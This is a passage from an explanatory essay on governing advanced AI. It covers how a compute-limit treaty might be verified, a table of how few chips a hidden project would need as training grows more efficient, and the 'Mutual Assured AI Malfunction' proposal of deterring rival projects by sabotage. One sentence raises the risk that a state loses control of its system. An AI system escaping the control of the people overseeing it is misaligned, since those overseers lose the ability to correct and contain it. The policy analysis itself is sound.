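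The methods that could start now rely on people. Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips secure enough to resist a competent government, and they had seen little progress in the year after the estimate was published. A treaty signed today would therefore depend mainly on informants, spies and inspectors in data centres. They might detect a large project, but perhaps too slowly. In the formal model of pacing, even a modest delay in detection can make cheating worthwhile.

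Baker and colleagues also warn that inspection equipment might leak trade secrets, and that a verification system that can see what every large data centre is doing would give a lot of power to whoever controlled it. They suggest leaving small users alone and requiring several parties to approve any action that shuts chips down. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would also involve monitoring researchers. They respond to the worry about power by arguing that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

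### The shrinking cluster

A government hiding a cluster of 100,000 chips would need to supply it with about 150 megawatts, since each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of cooling and other equipment. A power supply of that size is difficult to conceal. Scher and colleagues assume that better training methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. The table shows what the same project would need at that rate if it started later. The last column shows how far a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to keep permitted models at the same level of ability.

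| Years from now | Chips needed | Power (megawatts) | Ceiling that keeps ability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 150 | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 33,300 | 50 | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 11,100 | 17 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3,700 | 5.6 | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 1,230 | 1.9 | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 5 | 410 | 0.6 | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

After three years the project needs about 3,700 chips and less than 6 megawatts of power, an amount a factory might use. Intelligence agencies could easily have found the project at its original size, but they might miss it at this one. DeepSeek has already shown what a capable team can do with about 2,000 chips.

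A fixed threshold becomes more permissive every year. After three years, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that needs 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations, which the draft treaty would not monitor, could match the largest run it allows today. Sixteen H100s could complete the smaller run in a week.

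The treaty's administrators could lower the thresholds to keep up. In an emergency, their director could lower them alone for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. But the limit on undeclared chips would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to less than one after three years. Inspectors would then be looking for single machines in universities and small companies. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

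The table is based on progress continuing as before, but the ban on research is meant to stop that progress. The ban might slow it a great deal, because much of it comes from a few large labs that would have to obey. But people would still know the existing methods, and a secret project could keep its discoveries to itself. The thresholds and the ban on research therefore depend on each other. Governments that signed only the part about chips, which is easier to accept, would probably gain a few years.

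A limit on training also does not cover how people use finished models. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research much, so inspectors could mostly ignore how people used them. Amodei's 2026 account suggests that this is no longer safe to assume, because AI is already helping to build its successors. If so, inspectors would have to distinguish data centres where AI agents answer customers from those where they design better models. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors examine large-scale use as well as training, but that requires the technical layers that are not ready.

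### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might restrain each other without a treaty if each could wreck the other's most dangerous projects. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (now at Meta) proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

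A state that saw its rival close to a decisive lead would fear that the rival would dominate it or lose control of its system. It would try to stop the project, first by spying and covert cyberattacks that spoiled the training, then by open cyberattacks, and finally by bombing the data centres. If every state expected this, none would gain by racing to build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in roughly this position. They want governments to make it more stable by stating how they would respond and by building data centres away from cities.

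The main attraction of sabotage is that it can penalize defection in a prisoner's dilemma without requiring rivals to trust each other or set up a court or an inspectorate. It also poses the greatest threat to whoever is ahead, currently the American labs. That may make it more appealing to Chinese officials than to American officials, who want to keep their lead.

The threat works only if a state notices the project in time, is willing to attack and succeeds. If each had a 70% chance (an illustrative figure), the project would be stopped only about a third of the time. A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything might accept those odds.

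Detection is as hard here as it is under a treaty, and there would be no inspectors. Spies might see a huge new data centre, but they would have trouble telling a bid for superintelligence from the next commercial model. If the decisive step were a better training method, outsiders might see nothing. States that expected sabotage would also scatter their chips or put them underground, and copy their models to several places, which would protect them from attack but make any later treaty harder to verify.

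The other objection is that sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent. Supporters of sabotage can point to Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly built it, and no war followed. But Stuxnet did not end the Iranian programme, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas an attack on a data centre in Virginia or Guizhou would hit the home territory of a nuclear-armed country.

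Scher and colleagues keep the threat of sabotage in their treaty, but put inspections and sanctions ahead of it. This is safer because a government has ways to learn what its rival is doing before deciding whether to strike. Without them, it might mistake an accident in its own data centres for the start of an attack.
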